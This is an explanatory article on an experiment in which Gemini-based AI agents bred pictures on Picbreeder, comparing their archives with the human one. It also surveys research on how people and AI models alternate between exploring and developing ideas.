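An agent might keep returning to a find because it overrates the find, or because it judges it correctly but fails to move on. In this experiment, the agent might also not know that the archive already contains similar pictures. It sees a sample of the archive at the start of its session, but the sample drops out of its view a couple of steps later, so it can't compare its picture with the archive when it publishes. Forty copies of the model might each breed a fox, reasonably judge it a good likeness of a familiar object, and publish it, whereas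 a person who had bred forty foxes would know they were repeating themselves.

On this explanation, the archive gets trapped even though no single agent was stuck. That can't be the full explanation, because agents in the early tests published one minor variation after another even when they could see their whole session. Earle and colleagues remark that those agents treated every small change to a picture they already liked as worth sharing. The agents could tell good pictures from bad ones, but they seem to have been unable to recognise when a picture was too similar to one they had just published.

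### Two routes to a car

Both archives contain a car, and Earle and colleagues traced each car's published ancestors. The human lineage has six published pictures and runs from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The AI lineage has nine, which the agents titled, in order, Chrome Bird, Driver's Seat, Dashboard View, Vintage Chrome, Chrome Insignia, Vintage Hood Ornament, Chrome Roadster, Chrome Speedster, and Chrome Streamliner.

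Six of the nine titles contain the word "Chrome". The agents couldn't have copied it from one another, because the 100-picture sample didn't include titles. Either successive agents saw the same shiny metal in the pictures, or the model tends to use the word.

The AI lineage does include a leap, from a bird to a driver's seat, which is at least as big a change as going from a face to an eye. After that, though, every picture shows a car, part of a car, or an ornament that could sit on one, and the last three are all cars. An agent that inherited a roadster made a speedster, and the next agent made a streamliner, whereas the person who inherited the frog made a car.

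Quanta Magazine (2019) describes how Stanley bred a sports car on the site. He was evolving an image that looked like an alien's face when, by chance, the round eyes moved lower and began to resemble wheels. He noticed the resemblance and started breeding for a car instead. This all happened within a few generations, and later generations made the car sleeker. The agents' instructions did not rule out such a switch, since a car is as familiar an object as a face.

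Earle and colleagues conclude that people seem to take larger steps in meaning than the agents do, and Sakana AI repeats the point as a general finding. The evidence is rather thin, consisting mainly of this one pair of lineages, which Earle and colleagues picked because the cars at the end look alike. The number of generations between published pictures also differs. It was always 20 for the agents but ranged from 1 to 765 for people, so a large human step might simply be a long session. A better test, which none of the four scores provides, would measure the distance between the embeddings of every picture and its published parent, in both archives, and divide it by the number of generations between them.

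### Other models

Earle and colleagues also ran the experiment with other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Semantic Recall, and it also beat a mixed group in which each agent was a randomly chosen Gemini model. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite drifted towards busy, high-frequency patterns. Two versions of Qwen3-VL, which the researchers ran on their own computers, ended up producing only these patterns.

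Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than the older 2.5 Pro, both visually and on the quantitative measures. It often filled the archive with mushroom-like forms, and Earle and colleagues describe it as having "deeper perfectionist fixations". The small models seem not to have recognised good pictures at all and accepted noise, whereas Gemini 3 Pro recognised a good form and kept refining it. If this holds more widely, better judgement of single pictures won't be enough to produce a varied archive, and might even reduce variety by giving the model stronger favourites.

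One preview version of one newer model is not much evidence for a trend. But the comparison does mean that the agents in the table were the best the researchers had, so their low coverage scores did not come from picking a poor model.

### The agents' skull

The agents also evolved a skull, though it is considerably cruder than the one people bred. It came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which filled most of its archive with psychedelic patterns. Earle and colleagues tested the skull's network much as Kumar and colleagues had tested the human-bred skull and its trained copy. They shifted each weight in turn by amounts between −1 and 1 and published the sweeps that changed the most pixels.

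Most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, and they changed fairly smoothly. Similar changes had ruined the copy that gradient descent produced. But Earle and colleagues found no weight that had one clear effect, like the weights in the human-bred skull that opened the mouth or closed an eye.

The two sets of sweeps are not quite comparable. Kumar and colleagues chose sweeps that showed each network at its best but were still typical of the rest. Earle and colleagues chose the largest changes, which is a harsher test, so it is impressive that the skull survived it. Their method is also a poor way to show a weight that makes a small, neat change such as a wink, since few pixels would change.

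As with the human-bred skull, NEAT could explain the orderly network just as well as the way of searching could. Earle and colleagues also point out that the two skulls were different pictures. Training a second network to copy the agents' skull, as Kumar and colleagues did with the human-bred one, would at least remove that difference.

If the result holds up, anyone who branched from the agents' skull would apparently have had usable variations to choose from. At least in this case, the agents had what they needed for a long lineage but were not inclined to develop it in a new direction.

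### One human archive and no human judges

The agents' scores are averages over six runs, reported with standard errors, but the human scores come from the one archive that people built. A second Picbreeder archive, built by different volunteers, might have scored noticeably higher or lower, especially since a few devoted members did so much of the work on the first. We therefore don't know whether the difference between 0.614 and 0.681 in visual coverage is large compared with the difference between two human archives.

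No outside judge compared the two collections either. Earle and colleagues write that the human archive is plainly more evocative and diverse. They may well be right, and anyone can spot the duplicated foxes. But they knew which pictures came from people, and they designed their scores to capture the impression that the scores were then used to confirm. They suggest experiments in which people judge the pictures or use the system themselves under controlled conditions. Having a new group of people work with the same instructions, 100-picture sample and 20 generations as the agents would tell us more than further scoring of the old archive, because it would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who was choosing.

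Another limitation is that all the models date from 2025. Earle and colleagues have published their code, but no one appears to have replicated the work with a newer model. Cost may be one reason. They estimate that a run with full memory within each session, and as many pictures as the human archive, costs about $10,000, and they had spent about $150,000 on Gemini in total. Gemini 3 Pro did poorly, so the next model might not do better, but one preview's results are too little evidence to assume it would do worse.

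## Adding randomness, memory and varied personalities to the AI agents

Earle and colleagues also wanted to know why the agents kept returning to the same pictures. People act on whims, remember what they have just been looking at, and differ from one another. The researchers gave the agents a rough equivalent of each trait. They varied one at a time and kept the others at their defaults, which were no random choices, a memory of one earlier step and no assigned personality. They ran each setting six times, as in the main experiment.

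| Setting | Semantic Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% random choices | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 50% random choices | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% random choices | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| 100% random choices | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
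| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 2 steps | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of 20 steps, with a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
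| Every decision random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The standard errors are mostly about 0.001 for Semantic Recall and between 0.002 and 0.013 for the two coverage scores, so small differences mean little. With thirteen settings and four scores, a few results will also look good by chance.

### Random choices

Picbreeder's mutations are hard to control, so planning ahead doesn't help much, and Earle and colleagues suppose that users often chose on a whim. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and their training on tasks with checkable answers may also make them less inclined to act on a whim. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* provides some psychological evidence that people explore partly by choosing at random, and that they can do so more when it is useful.

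The agents got a fixed amount of randomness instead. At each breeding step, the program had a set probability of replacing the agent's choice with a random action. Usually it picked one of the 15 pictures as the only parent. One time in ten it switched colour on or off instead, and it sometimes changed the mutation settings as well. The agent still decided which archive picture to start from, and the model still rated the archive.

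With a 25% probability of choosing at random, the agents made about five random choices per session. Visual coverage rose by about a third of the gap between the default agents and people, and semantic coverage by about 60% of it. Semantic Recall did not fall. The archives contained fewer repeated foxes and fishbones, though Earle and colleagues found the pictures somewhat less sharp.

The breeding rules may explain why this works. Each new set includes a copy of the picture the agent chose, so an agent that likes a fox can keep choosing it for the whole session. A random pick usually lands on one of the other pictures, so the fox disappears from the set and the agent has to work with something else. It can then breed its way back to the fox or go in another direction.

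How often an agent acts at random also matters. At 25%, it makes an average of three choices of its own between random actions. At 50% it makes one, and at 75% it rarely gets two in a row. In the earlier example of ten places in a row, a jump was worth more if the searcher climbed before judging where it had landed, and an agent that is often moved at random has little time to climb. At 75% the archives were still widely spread, but Semantic Recall had fallen to 0.084.

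At 100%, the agent chose a starting picture and all the breeding was random, which Earle and colleagues liken to one very drastic mutation. They still saw a few recognisable forms, and they conclude that a model can steer evolution slowly just by branching and rating. The scores support this only weakly, since Semantic Recall was 0.082 against 0.080 for entirely random choice, a lead not much larger than its margin of error.

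Family trees stayed lopsided at every level of randomness. Earle and colleagues take this as a sign of "stubborn favoritism", because the model had a clear favourite even when choosing from varied or very noisy pictures. But the random actions never affected the choice of what to branch from, so nothing in the design would have directly broken that habit. Choosing the starting picture at random in, say, a quarter of sessions would test whether a different starting point helps an agent that otherwise chooses for itself.

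A quite different task gives a similar curve. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o try to open a simulated lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another. At random, the program told the model the opposite of what its last move had done. The model solved 7 of 30 trials when all reports were accurate and about 20 of 30 when 40% were false, but it did worse again at higher rates. Repeated sequences of moves were also about a quarter less common at the 40% level. The noise probably helped by interrupting a loop of repeated moves, and Zenkri and Brock don't think it improved the model's reasoning.

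In Picbreeder, too, random choices gave the agents more accidents and moved them off local optima, which helped a little with leaping. They did not make the model better at recognising a good picture, and too much randomness made refinement worse.

### Memory

A human visitor has a general impression of the archive and of the pictures from the last few minutes, without seeing them all at once. Earle and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model has nothing quite like this. They could only control how many earlier steps of the session stayed in the model's context, the text and images it receives. They expected a longer context to help agents notice when they were stuck, but worried that it might overwhelm them.

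Without memory, the agents published duplicates, and both coverage scores fell well below those of entirely random choice. But these agents did best on the companion score, which averages how closely each picture matches its nearest noun. They kept refining whatever was in front of them and could not see that they had already done so. Earle and colleagues point out that an archive can do well on this score by repeating one clear picture endlessly.

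Remembering one step was enough to prevent the worst of this, because an agent could see when it was about to repeat its last choice. It also gave the best Semantic Recall of any memory setting. Remembering a second step lowered Semantic Recall and both coverage scores.

With ten steps, the archives in several runs filled with almost photorealistic pictures of soda cans seen from above, which were nearly absent at every other setting. The project page shows one of these runs, in which the agents published 3,123 pictures. Every picture in its top-rated list shows a can lid and has the maximum score of 5.00, with titles such as "Pop Top" and "Photorealistic Can Top".

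A lid is mostly concentric rings, which these networks draw easily because they receive each point's distance from the centre. It is also a familiar object, so the agents were following their instructions. But hundreds of lids add almost nothing to Semantic Recall, and this setting had the lowest average, 0.079.

Earle and colleagues suggest that a longer memory creates a feedback loop, in which an agent's earlier choices stay in view and reinforce the goal it has already settled on. The rating system could then spread this habit to other agents, especially because ratings stop at 5, so even a completely new kind of picture can at best tie with a picture of a lid.

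Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes similar behaviour in the model that Earle and colleagues used. When the model played Pokémon, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown far beyond 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The report calls this evidence anecdotal.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more carefully in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five models proposed experiments on seven chemistry, biology and materials datasets. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but their proposals stayed close to the candidates already in their context. When the researchers hid the past results but left the models a statistical tool that had learned from them, the models chose uncertain candidates much more often, though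 their scores didn't consistently improve. The models probably avoided the repetition seen on Picbreeder because the tool still kept track of the results, whereas a Picbreeder agent with no memory had no record at all.

The longest memory, 20 steps, covered the whole session, so when the agent published, it could see the original 100-picture sample and up to 300 pictures from its own breeding. But Earle and colleagues also changed the instructions at this setting, requiring the agent to name the most similar picture in the archive, explain how its own differed, and avoid publishing anything redundant or boring.

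Earle and colleagues describe diversity as peaking here, but the table only partly supports this. Semantic coverage was 0.697, almost the same as with one step, and visual coverage was lower. The family trees were more balanced, close to the human level, but the pictures were often abstract and busy. Earle and colleagues suggest that the model either had too much to look at or was under pressure to be original and had to publish after 20 generations, whether or not the picture was finished.

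Since the memory and the instruction changed together, the experiment can't show which one mattered. Running 20 steps without the instruction, and one step with the instruction and the archive sample still in view, would separate their effects. In the chemistry experiments, telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration, so the instruction may have mattered less than one would expect.

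Memory thus had opposite effects depending on its length. One step of memory helped agents recognise that they were repeating themselves. With ten steps, they refined one subject to a very high finish but showed no sign of moving on to another.

### Personalities

Picbreeder's users had different tastes. One prolific user, BurnedDirt, concentrated on simple shapes and straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces. To imitate this variety, Earle and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,000 personality traits that might influence an agent without giving it an explicit goal. One trait was "You act like a plumber searching for leaks in the visual pipes", and another was a preference for pictures that evoke the smell of campfire smoke.

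Each run drew 10, 100 or 1,000 of these traits, and each session added one, chosen at random, to the start of the agent's instructions. Every agent was still Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each trait applied to about 200 sessions in a run with 10 traits and about two in a run with 1,000.

Giving the agents ten personalities hardly changed the coverage scores. Earle and colleagues think each agent kept to its own part of the archive. One agent, whose trait was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay", filled its part with nearly identical swatches of that colour. A plain red swatch isn't a familiar object, so the trait seems to have overridden the main instruction.

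Larger numbers of personalities helped much more. With 100, Semantic Recall matched the human figure, and visual coverage closed about two thirds of the gap between the default agents and people. With 1,000, semantic coverage reached 0.734 against 0.730 for people, a tie given the standard error of 0.013. Tree balance rose above the human figure, at least partly because the agents no longer shared one set of favourites. Some traits may also have affected it directly, such as one describing a short attention span and a habit of restarting from scratch.

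Sakana AI says that varied personalities "substantially" improve exploration, and the scores support this. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in these large-population archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that showed nothing recognisable. Such patterns were almost absent at the other settings.

### Why meaningless patterns score well

Semantic coverage depends on the captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes, and even a caption for a meaningless pattern has to describe something. If the model captions one pattern as a city at night and another as a woven basket, the two captions will be far apart in meaning even though neither pattern depicts anything.

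*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that when a question mentioned a picture but none was attached, all the leading models it tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases. Captioning a real but meaningless picture is a different task, but it gives models the same opportunity to invent details.

The radius also depends on the number of patterns. In an archive of 2,000 pictures, 10 to 20% is 200 to 400 patterns. If their captions are scattered, the 100 representatives can't cover them all closely, and the radius grows.

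Meaningless pictures don't always raise the score, though. The archive built entirely from random choices was full of them and scored only 0.692. The personality agents' patterns must have differed in some way, probably because the agents had selected them for seeming to match a trait.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had shown how selection can produce such pictures. They evolved images from the same kind of network that Picbreeder uses, but replaced the user with a classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each category, the program kept the image that scored the highest confidence. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence in the kept images was 88%, about the same as for real photographs. Most of the images were unrecognisable to people.

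Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. Their main explanation for not getting them is that a classifier only needs to learn what separates one category from the others. One image it labelled a starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but did not show one. The classifier also divides the whole space of possible pictures into categories, and most of that space is nothing like a photograph, so a strange image can lie deep inside the "starfish" region.

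Something similar could happen with an agent looking for the visual equivalent of a wailing siren. At each step it picks whichever pattern seems slightly more siren-like, and the result may match what the model associates with a siren without looking like anything to a person. The same model then writes the captions, so the pattern has a good chance of prompting a specific caption too. The comparison is limited because Nguyen and colleagues' program ran for thousands of generations and followed an exact confidence score, while each agent ran for 20 generations and relied on its own judgment.

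Classifiers have changed a great deal since 2014, but the weakness remains. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The transformer's median confidence in the evolved images was 79%, or 92% with a longer search.

Scores based on embeddings can also be gamed. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, started with a white canvas and kept any random pixel change that raised the image's similarity to a chosen caption. They changed less than 1% of the pixel values, yet the nearly blank images had a higher average similarity to their captions than real photographs did (0.33 against 0.27). The Picbreeder agents never saw their scores, so they could not have optimized for them this way. But anyone who rewarded agents for raising Semantic Recall or coverage would risk the same result.

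Earle and colleagues also suggest that the patterns might act as "hubs". Successive agents with different traits might each adjust a pattern to suit themselves until it fits many descriptions at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, showed that such images can exist by building one that matched the titles of ten famous artworks. Its similarity to each title was about 0.54, while the artworks themselves reached only about 0.3 with their own titles. They found that image through deliberate search, whereas the agents would have had to create theirs by accident. Earle and colleagues propose captioning each pattern several times. If the captions for the same pattern vary widely, some of the spread comes from the captioning and not from the archive.

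Another, simpler explanation is that some agents were told to like noise. Earle and colleagues mention a trait that favours bad analogue television reception. In their published random sample of 40 traits, at least three others also favour such patterns, in the form of tape errors, video feedback and fractals. If the full set has a similar proportion, about a tenth of the sessions used a trait that encouraged busy patterns.

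Nobody has recalculated the scores without the patterns, so it is unclear how much of the 0.734 depends on them. The other improvements are more secure. Tree balance doesn't depend on the content of the pictures, and Semantic Recall stayed at the human level, so the recognisable part of the archive did not get worse. Visual coverage doesn't use captions, but *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) warns that distances between embeddings can mix up content with style, and a set of unusual textures could also raise the coverage score.

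### Starting from someone else's picture

Earle and colleagues suggest why 1,000 personalities might do better than 10. With 10, an agent would find roughly ten pictures by its own personality in the 100-picture sample, and could continue with one of them. With 1,000, it would usually find none. It would have to start from a picture that suited another personality's taste, or from scratch, and the mismatch might push it further than it would otherwise go. They hope this could recover some of "the boldness of human leaps of invention".

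This resembles what happened on the original site, where a later user with different interests often took a picture somewhere its creator hadn't intended. It also fits the increase in visual coverage between 10 and 100 personalities. But Earle and colleagues did not measure how far the agents moved from their starting pictures, and they say that the 1,000 agents might just have divided the archive into many smaller territories. Measuring that distance for 10, 100 and 1,000 personalities would help settle this.

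If they are right, personalities helped with leaping by giving agents less comfortable starting points. The personalities also made agents worse at recognising, because agents playing a role accepted patterns that a viewer without that role would have rejected.

The researchers tested each change only by itself. Making a quarter of choices at random and using 100 personalities both widened the archive without measurably lowering Semantic Recall, so they would be an obvious pair to combine. The combined gain might be smaller than the sum of the two, because both work by moving an agent away from its favourites. Earle and colleagues think most of the settings should be run for longer.

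None of the three experiments let agents choose how long their sessions lasted, although the code already allows it. A personality like the meticulous watchmaker's in the published sample might make an agent patient enough to use that freedom well, but the researchers haven't reported trying this. People could also judge how many of the grey patterns are worth keeping.

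## How people alternate between exploring and developing an idea

The AI agents on Picbreeder worked in sessions of a fixed length, but people mostly decide for themselves when to leave one idea and look for another. Researchers have studied these decisions across whole careers, in a 15-minute computer game and in lists of ideas, and some have made similar measurements of AI models.

### Hot streaks in careers

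Many people produce their most successful work in a burst, which Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) call a *hot streak*. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* examines what artists, film directors and scientists were working on around the time a hot streak began. The researchers measured success by auction prices for artists, IMDb ratings for directors, and citations within ten years for scientists. They assumed that a career has a usual level of success and a period at a higher level, then found the dates for that period that best fitted the person's record.

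They also needed a measure of how varied each person's work was. For the artists, they used an image-recognition network to compute embeddings of more than 800,000 images, and grouped nearby works into styles. They grouped films by plot and cast, and each scientist's papers by the references they shared. They then calculated a variety score, the *entropy*:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here n is the number of works in the period and pᵢ is the share of them in style i. H is 0 if every work is in the same style and 1 if every work is in a different one. If a painter makes six pictures, with three in one style, two in another and one in a third, H is about 0.56. If five are in one style and one is in another, H is about 0.25.

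Jackson Pollock's score fell from 0.59 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it, which coincided with his drip paintings of 1946 to 1950. The chemist John Fenn's score fell from 0.55 to 0.25 when he concentrated on electrospray ionization, the work that later won him a Nobel Prize. To see whether such changes were typical, Liu and colleagues moved the start of each streak to a random point in the same career, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the real averages with the randomised ones.

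| | Artists | Film directors | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2,128 | 4,337 | 20,040 |
| Variety before the streak (z-score) | 4.24 | 2.94 | 13.90 |
| Variety during the streak (z-score) | −2.42 | −8.54 | −22.71 |
| Extra chance of a streak starting when a person narrows down after exploring | 20.5% | 13.8% | 19.2% |

A z-score is the number of standard deviations between the real average and the randomised one. In all three groups, people's work was unusually varied before a streak and unusually focused during it. The z-scores for scientists are larger at least partly because there were so many scientists, so the scores don't measure how strong the pattern is.

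A streak was more likely to start only when people explored first and then narrowed down. When they narrowed down without exploring first, or explored without narrowing down afterwards, a streak was less likely to start than at a random moment. The increase in the last row of the table is relative, so if a streak had a 5% chance of starting at a random moment, a 20% increase would make it 6%. Liu and colleagues describe the overall effect as modest.

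The scientists tended not to concentrate on their most recent topic, their most cited one, or the one they had worked on most, which is a clue to how people recognise a promising find. Similarly, most top-rated pictures on Picbreeder did not have a top-rated parent. The AI agents mostly saw pictures that were highly rated, often branched from or new, which are close equivalents of the properties that the scientists' chosen topics tended to lack.

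The study provides less evidence about leaping, or using a find to reach something quite different. After a streak ended, people's work was about as varied as it was at a random point in their careers. If success regularly prompted such leaps, one might expect unusually varied work at that point.

Career records also cannot show that exploring and then narrowing down causes success, because Liu and colleagues only observed careers and did not assign anyone a way of working. Success may instead cause the narrowing. A painter whose new style sells has a reason to paint more of it, and a scientist with a well-cited paper may find it easier to attract money and collaborators. Scientists' teams were unusually small before a streak and grew during it, which fits this explanation. The measures of success might also reward focus directly, if collectors pay more for a painter's signature style. The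 pattern held after statistical controls for career stage and each person's usual habits. But the data cover only people whose careers were long enough to analyse, so they probably miss anyone who explored, committed to a bad idea and gave up.

### Collecting shapes made of ten squares

In a laboratory game, dealers and funders have no influence on what people make. In *Creative foraging*, Hart, Mayo and colleagues (2017) gave 100 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem a row of ten connected squares on a screen. Each move shifted one square, and all ten had to stay joined along their edges. The researchers asked players to look for shapes they found "interesting and beautiful" and save them in a gallery. Much as on Picbreeder, players had no target. The squares can form 36,446 shapes, so the researchers could calculate the shortest route between any two.

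In 15 minutes, the players made an average of 306 moves and saved 46 shapes. They tended to save shapes in bursts, so a program divided each game into phases based on the time between saves. The program labeled a phase as exploring if the gaps were growing and as exploiting if they were shrinking. The typical player went through about seven phases of each.

When exploring, players made about nine moves between saved shapes and took a route nearly three times as long as necessary, compared with about four moves and a route only about a third longer than necessary when exploiting. The shapes within a burst also resembled one another. People who hadn't played the game looked at sets of four shapes, three from one burst and one from another, and picked the odd one out about twice as often as chance. Different players repeatedly found the same kinds of shape, such as digits, letters and aeroplanes.

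Players left a category long before they ran out of shapes, after saving on average only 6.8% of them. That percentage exaggerates how early they left, because the total includes every shape that any of the 100 players found. In the theory of animal foraging, an animal leaves a patch of food when it starts to find less there. But the next shape in a category was usually only one or two moves away, so players weren't leaving because more shapes had become hard to find. Hart and colleagues suggest that the first shape of a kind is worth more to a player than a later one, although they did not ask players to rate their interest as they played.

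The shapes that started a burst were often ambiguous. One player discovered the digits through a shape that looked roughly like a 9, and only later made more typical digits. About half of these starting shapes belonged to more than one category, compared with 15% of the other saved shapes. Only 23% of the players who found such a shape began a burst from it. The study doesn't show whether the rest missed the resemblance or saw it and weren't interested. Giving AI agents the same game would produce a percentage to compare with the 23%, which would show how people and AI systems differ in recognising lucky finds more directly than the Picbreeder scores do.

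Players also had consistent personal styles. Those who explored longer before finding a category also stayed with it longer. The correlation between the two durations, measured in moves, was 0.78.

The game is a poor test of refining and leaping, however. A player who has made a 9 can make a 6 next, but that doesn't improve the 9. Changing direction is also easy, because the next shape is typically four moves away whether it belongs to the same category or another. A Picbreeder user needed many generations to get from one recognisable object to another, so they had much more to lose by moving on.

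### Why a simulated player needs to lose interest

In *Creative exploration as a scale-invariant search on a meaning landscape*, Hart, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce this behaviour with simulated players. They scored each shape in each of the six most common categories. A shape that many people had saved as a digit got a high digit score, and the scores of nearby shapes fell tenfold with each move away from it.

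Unlike people, a simulated player that always moved to the highest-scoring neighbour went from a letter to an aeroplane to a digit, because shapes from different categories lie side by side. The researchers then gave it *attention*, which built up in one category and made it ignore the others. It collected one digit after another but rarely left the digits, even though the rules stopped it from returning to any shape it had already visited. They then added *saturation*, which grew as the player collected shapes in a category and reduced its attention to that category. The player began to alternate between wandering and collecting, as people do, only after this change.

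In the version that fitted the human data best, attention to a category changes at each step as follows:

new a = a + g × [(s / b) × (a / A) − a]

Here a is the attention to the category, s is the current shape's score in it, b is the saturation, A is the total attention to all categories, and g sets the speed. Once attention is high enough, b also increases by a × s at every step.

When all of the player's attention is on digits, a / A is 1 and attention drifts towards s / b, the score divided by the saturation. With a score of 8 and a saturation of 2, attention drifts towards 4. Once the player has collected enough digits to raise the saturation to 16, it drifts towards 0.5. If the player needs an attention above 1 to stay on a category, the player will now start wandering again, even though nearby digits score as highly as before. The value of g also accounts for most of the difference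 between quick and thorough players.

The player without saturation resembles the Picbreeder agents with a ten-step memory, which filled whole archives with soda cans. Each agent was a fresh copy of the model, so it could not have built up saturation from cans that earlier agents had bred. The simulation also suggests why a warning against duplicates might not be enough, since a player can avoid every exact repeat and still stay in one category.

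The simulations show that a model in which saturation suppresses attention can produce the human pattern. They don't prove that people have anything like saturation, because some quite different mechanism might produce the pattern too. There were about 43 million possible ways to connect meaning, attention and saturation. Hart and colleagues cut these to 6,561, partly by requiring saturation to suppress attention, and then compared the behaviour of 128 versions with that of the human players.

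### Flexibility and persistence

Psychologists often study how people generate ideas by asking them to list, for example, unusual uses for a brick. In *Hedonic Tone and Activation Level in the Mood–Creativity Link* (2008), De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad proposed that people can reach original ideas by two routes. *Flexibility* means moving between many categories of idea, and researchers measure it by counting the categories in a list. *Persistence* means exploring a few categories in depth, and they measure it by counting the ideas within each one. Someone who suggests using a brick as a doll's house, an exercise weight and a coaster is being flexible, while someone who suggests using it to break a window, break a lock and crack nuts is being persistent.

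Their evidence came from four studies in which the experimenters changed people's moods. People in active moods, such as anger, fear or happiness, had more ideas and more original ones than people who were sad or relaxed. Happy people did better mainly by being more flexible, and angry or fearful people by being more persistent. Because the experimenters set the moods, these studies are better evidence about cause than the career data, at least for mood's effect on the number and originality of ideas. The evidence for the two routes, flexibility and persistence, is weaker because it rests on a statistical link between mood, the make-up of people's lists of ideas and originality.

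Nijstad, De Dreu and colleagues (2010) reviewed this research in *The dual pathway to creativity model* and concluded that lists covering more categories tend to contain more original ideas, but that people can also reach original ideas by exploring a few categories thoroughly. Thorough exploration plausibly helps because the obvious ideas in any category come first.

If so, staying with one subject isn't a fault in itself. But breeding forty foxes is only useful if the later ones differ from the early ones in some way that matters, and the agents' foxes mostly didn't.

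### Counting jumps in people's lists and in AI models' lists

Counting categories by hand is slow, and the usual alternative, looking for pauses between answers, doesn't work for AI models because their timing doesn't indicate when they change subject. Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024) therefore automated the count in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*. They computed an embedding for every answer and grouped the answers into categories, 26 of them for uses of a brick. They counted a *jump* when an answer was in a different category from the previous one and the two embeddings were far enough apart. They adjusted the distance cut-off until the method agreed with at least 80% of the jumps, and at least 80% of the non-jumps, that one of them had marked by hand.

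They applied this to 220 students in Amsterdam and to 440 lists from eight AI models of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The students had ten minutes to list uses for a brick, ten for a paperclip, and two minutes to name animals. In their first 18 uses for an object, the more persistent people made 7 to 12 jumps and the most flexible made 15 or more.

The AI models jumped about as often as the people did when listing uses. But each model tended to be either persistent or flexible with a given object, and some changed sides. Llama and Gemini were mostly persistent with the brick and mostly flexible with the paperclip. The correlation between the number of jumps in the two lists was 0.42 for people and 0.22 for models, so a person's style carried over from one object to the other more than a model's did. When naming animals, the models were much more persistent than people.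 (Nath and colleagues left out two models that just listed animals in alphabetical order.)

Among people, persistent and flexible lists were about equally original, which is consistent with the idea of two routes. Among the models, flexible lists were more original, so staying in one category helped models less than it helped people. The models' answers were also more original than people's on average, but the scoring program did not measure usefulness and would rate an absurd use for a brick highly.

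Changing a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, did not affect the number of jumps between uses. But on Picbreeder, replacing a quarter of the agents' choices with random actions widened the archive. Randomness in a model's words and randomness in its decisions seem to have quite different effects.

All eight models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The method also has a limitation that testing newer models would not fix. It records when people change the subject, but the task ends before they have to do anything with an idea. A person who makes 17 jumps in a row might be unable to concentrate, or might be about to pick the best of the 18 ideas and work on it for a year, and the list would look the same either way.

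Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models on finding uses for objects. All of them beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers were as good as the top 10% of human answers. The researchers point out that this kind of test leaves out selecting, refining and evaluating ideas.

### Teams of people against teams of AI models

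Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, set a more demanding task. They recruited 462 people, mostly students, in 114 teams of three or six. Each team had up to 12 minutes per problem to agree on one novel and useful idea. The six problems included plastic waste, staff leaving a company, and an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". Teams of three or six AI agents worked on the same problems, using GPT-4.1, o3 or a mixture of models, all from 2025.

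The 114 human teams produced 341 usable ideas and the AI teams produced 4,541. GPT-4.1 rewrote each idea in the same plain style, in under 100 words, to hide who had written it. Five trained judges then rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source. Hu and colleagues rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

| Average rating | Human teams | AI teams | Difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d) |
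|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 | 1.29 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.08 |
| Creativity | 0.151 | 0.297 | 1.50 |

With a difference of 1.50 standard deviations, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time, if both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width. The AI teams scored higher on all six problems. Their top 5% of ideas averaged 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the top 5% from people. Haase and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the task, the judges and some of the models were different.

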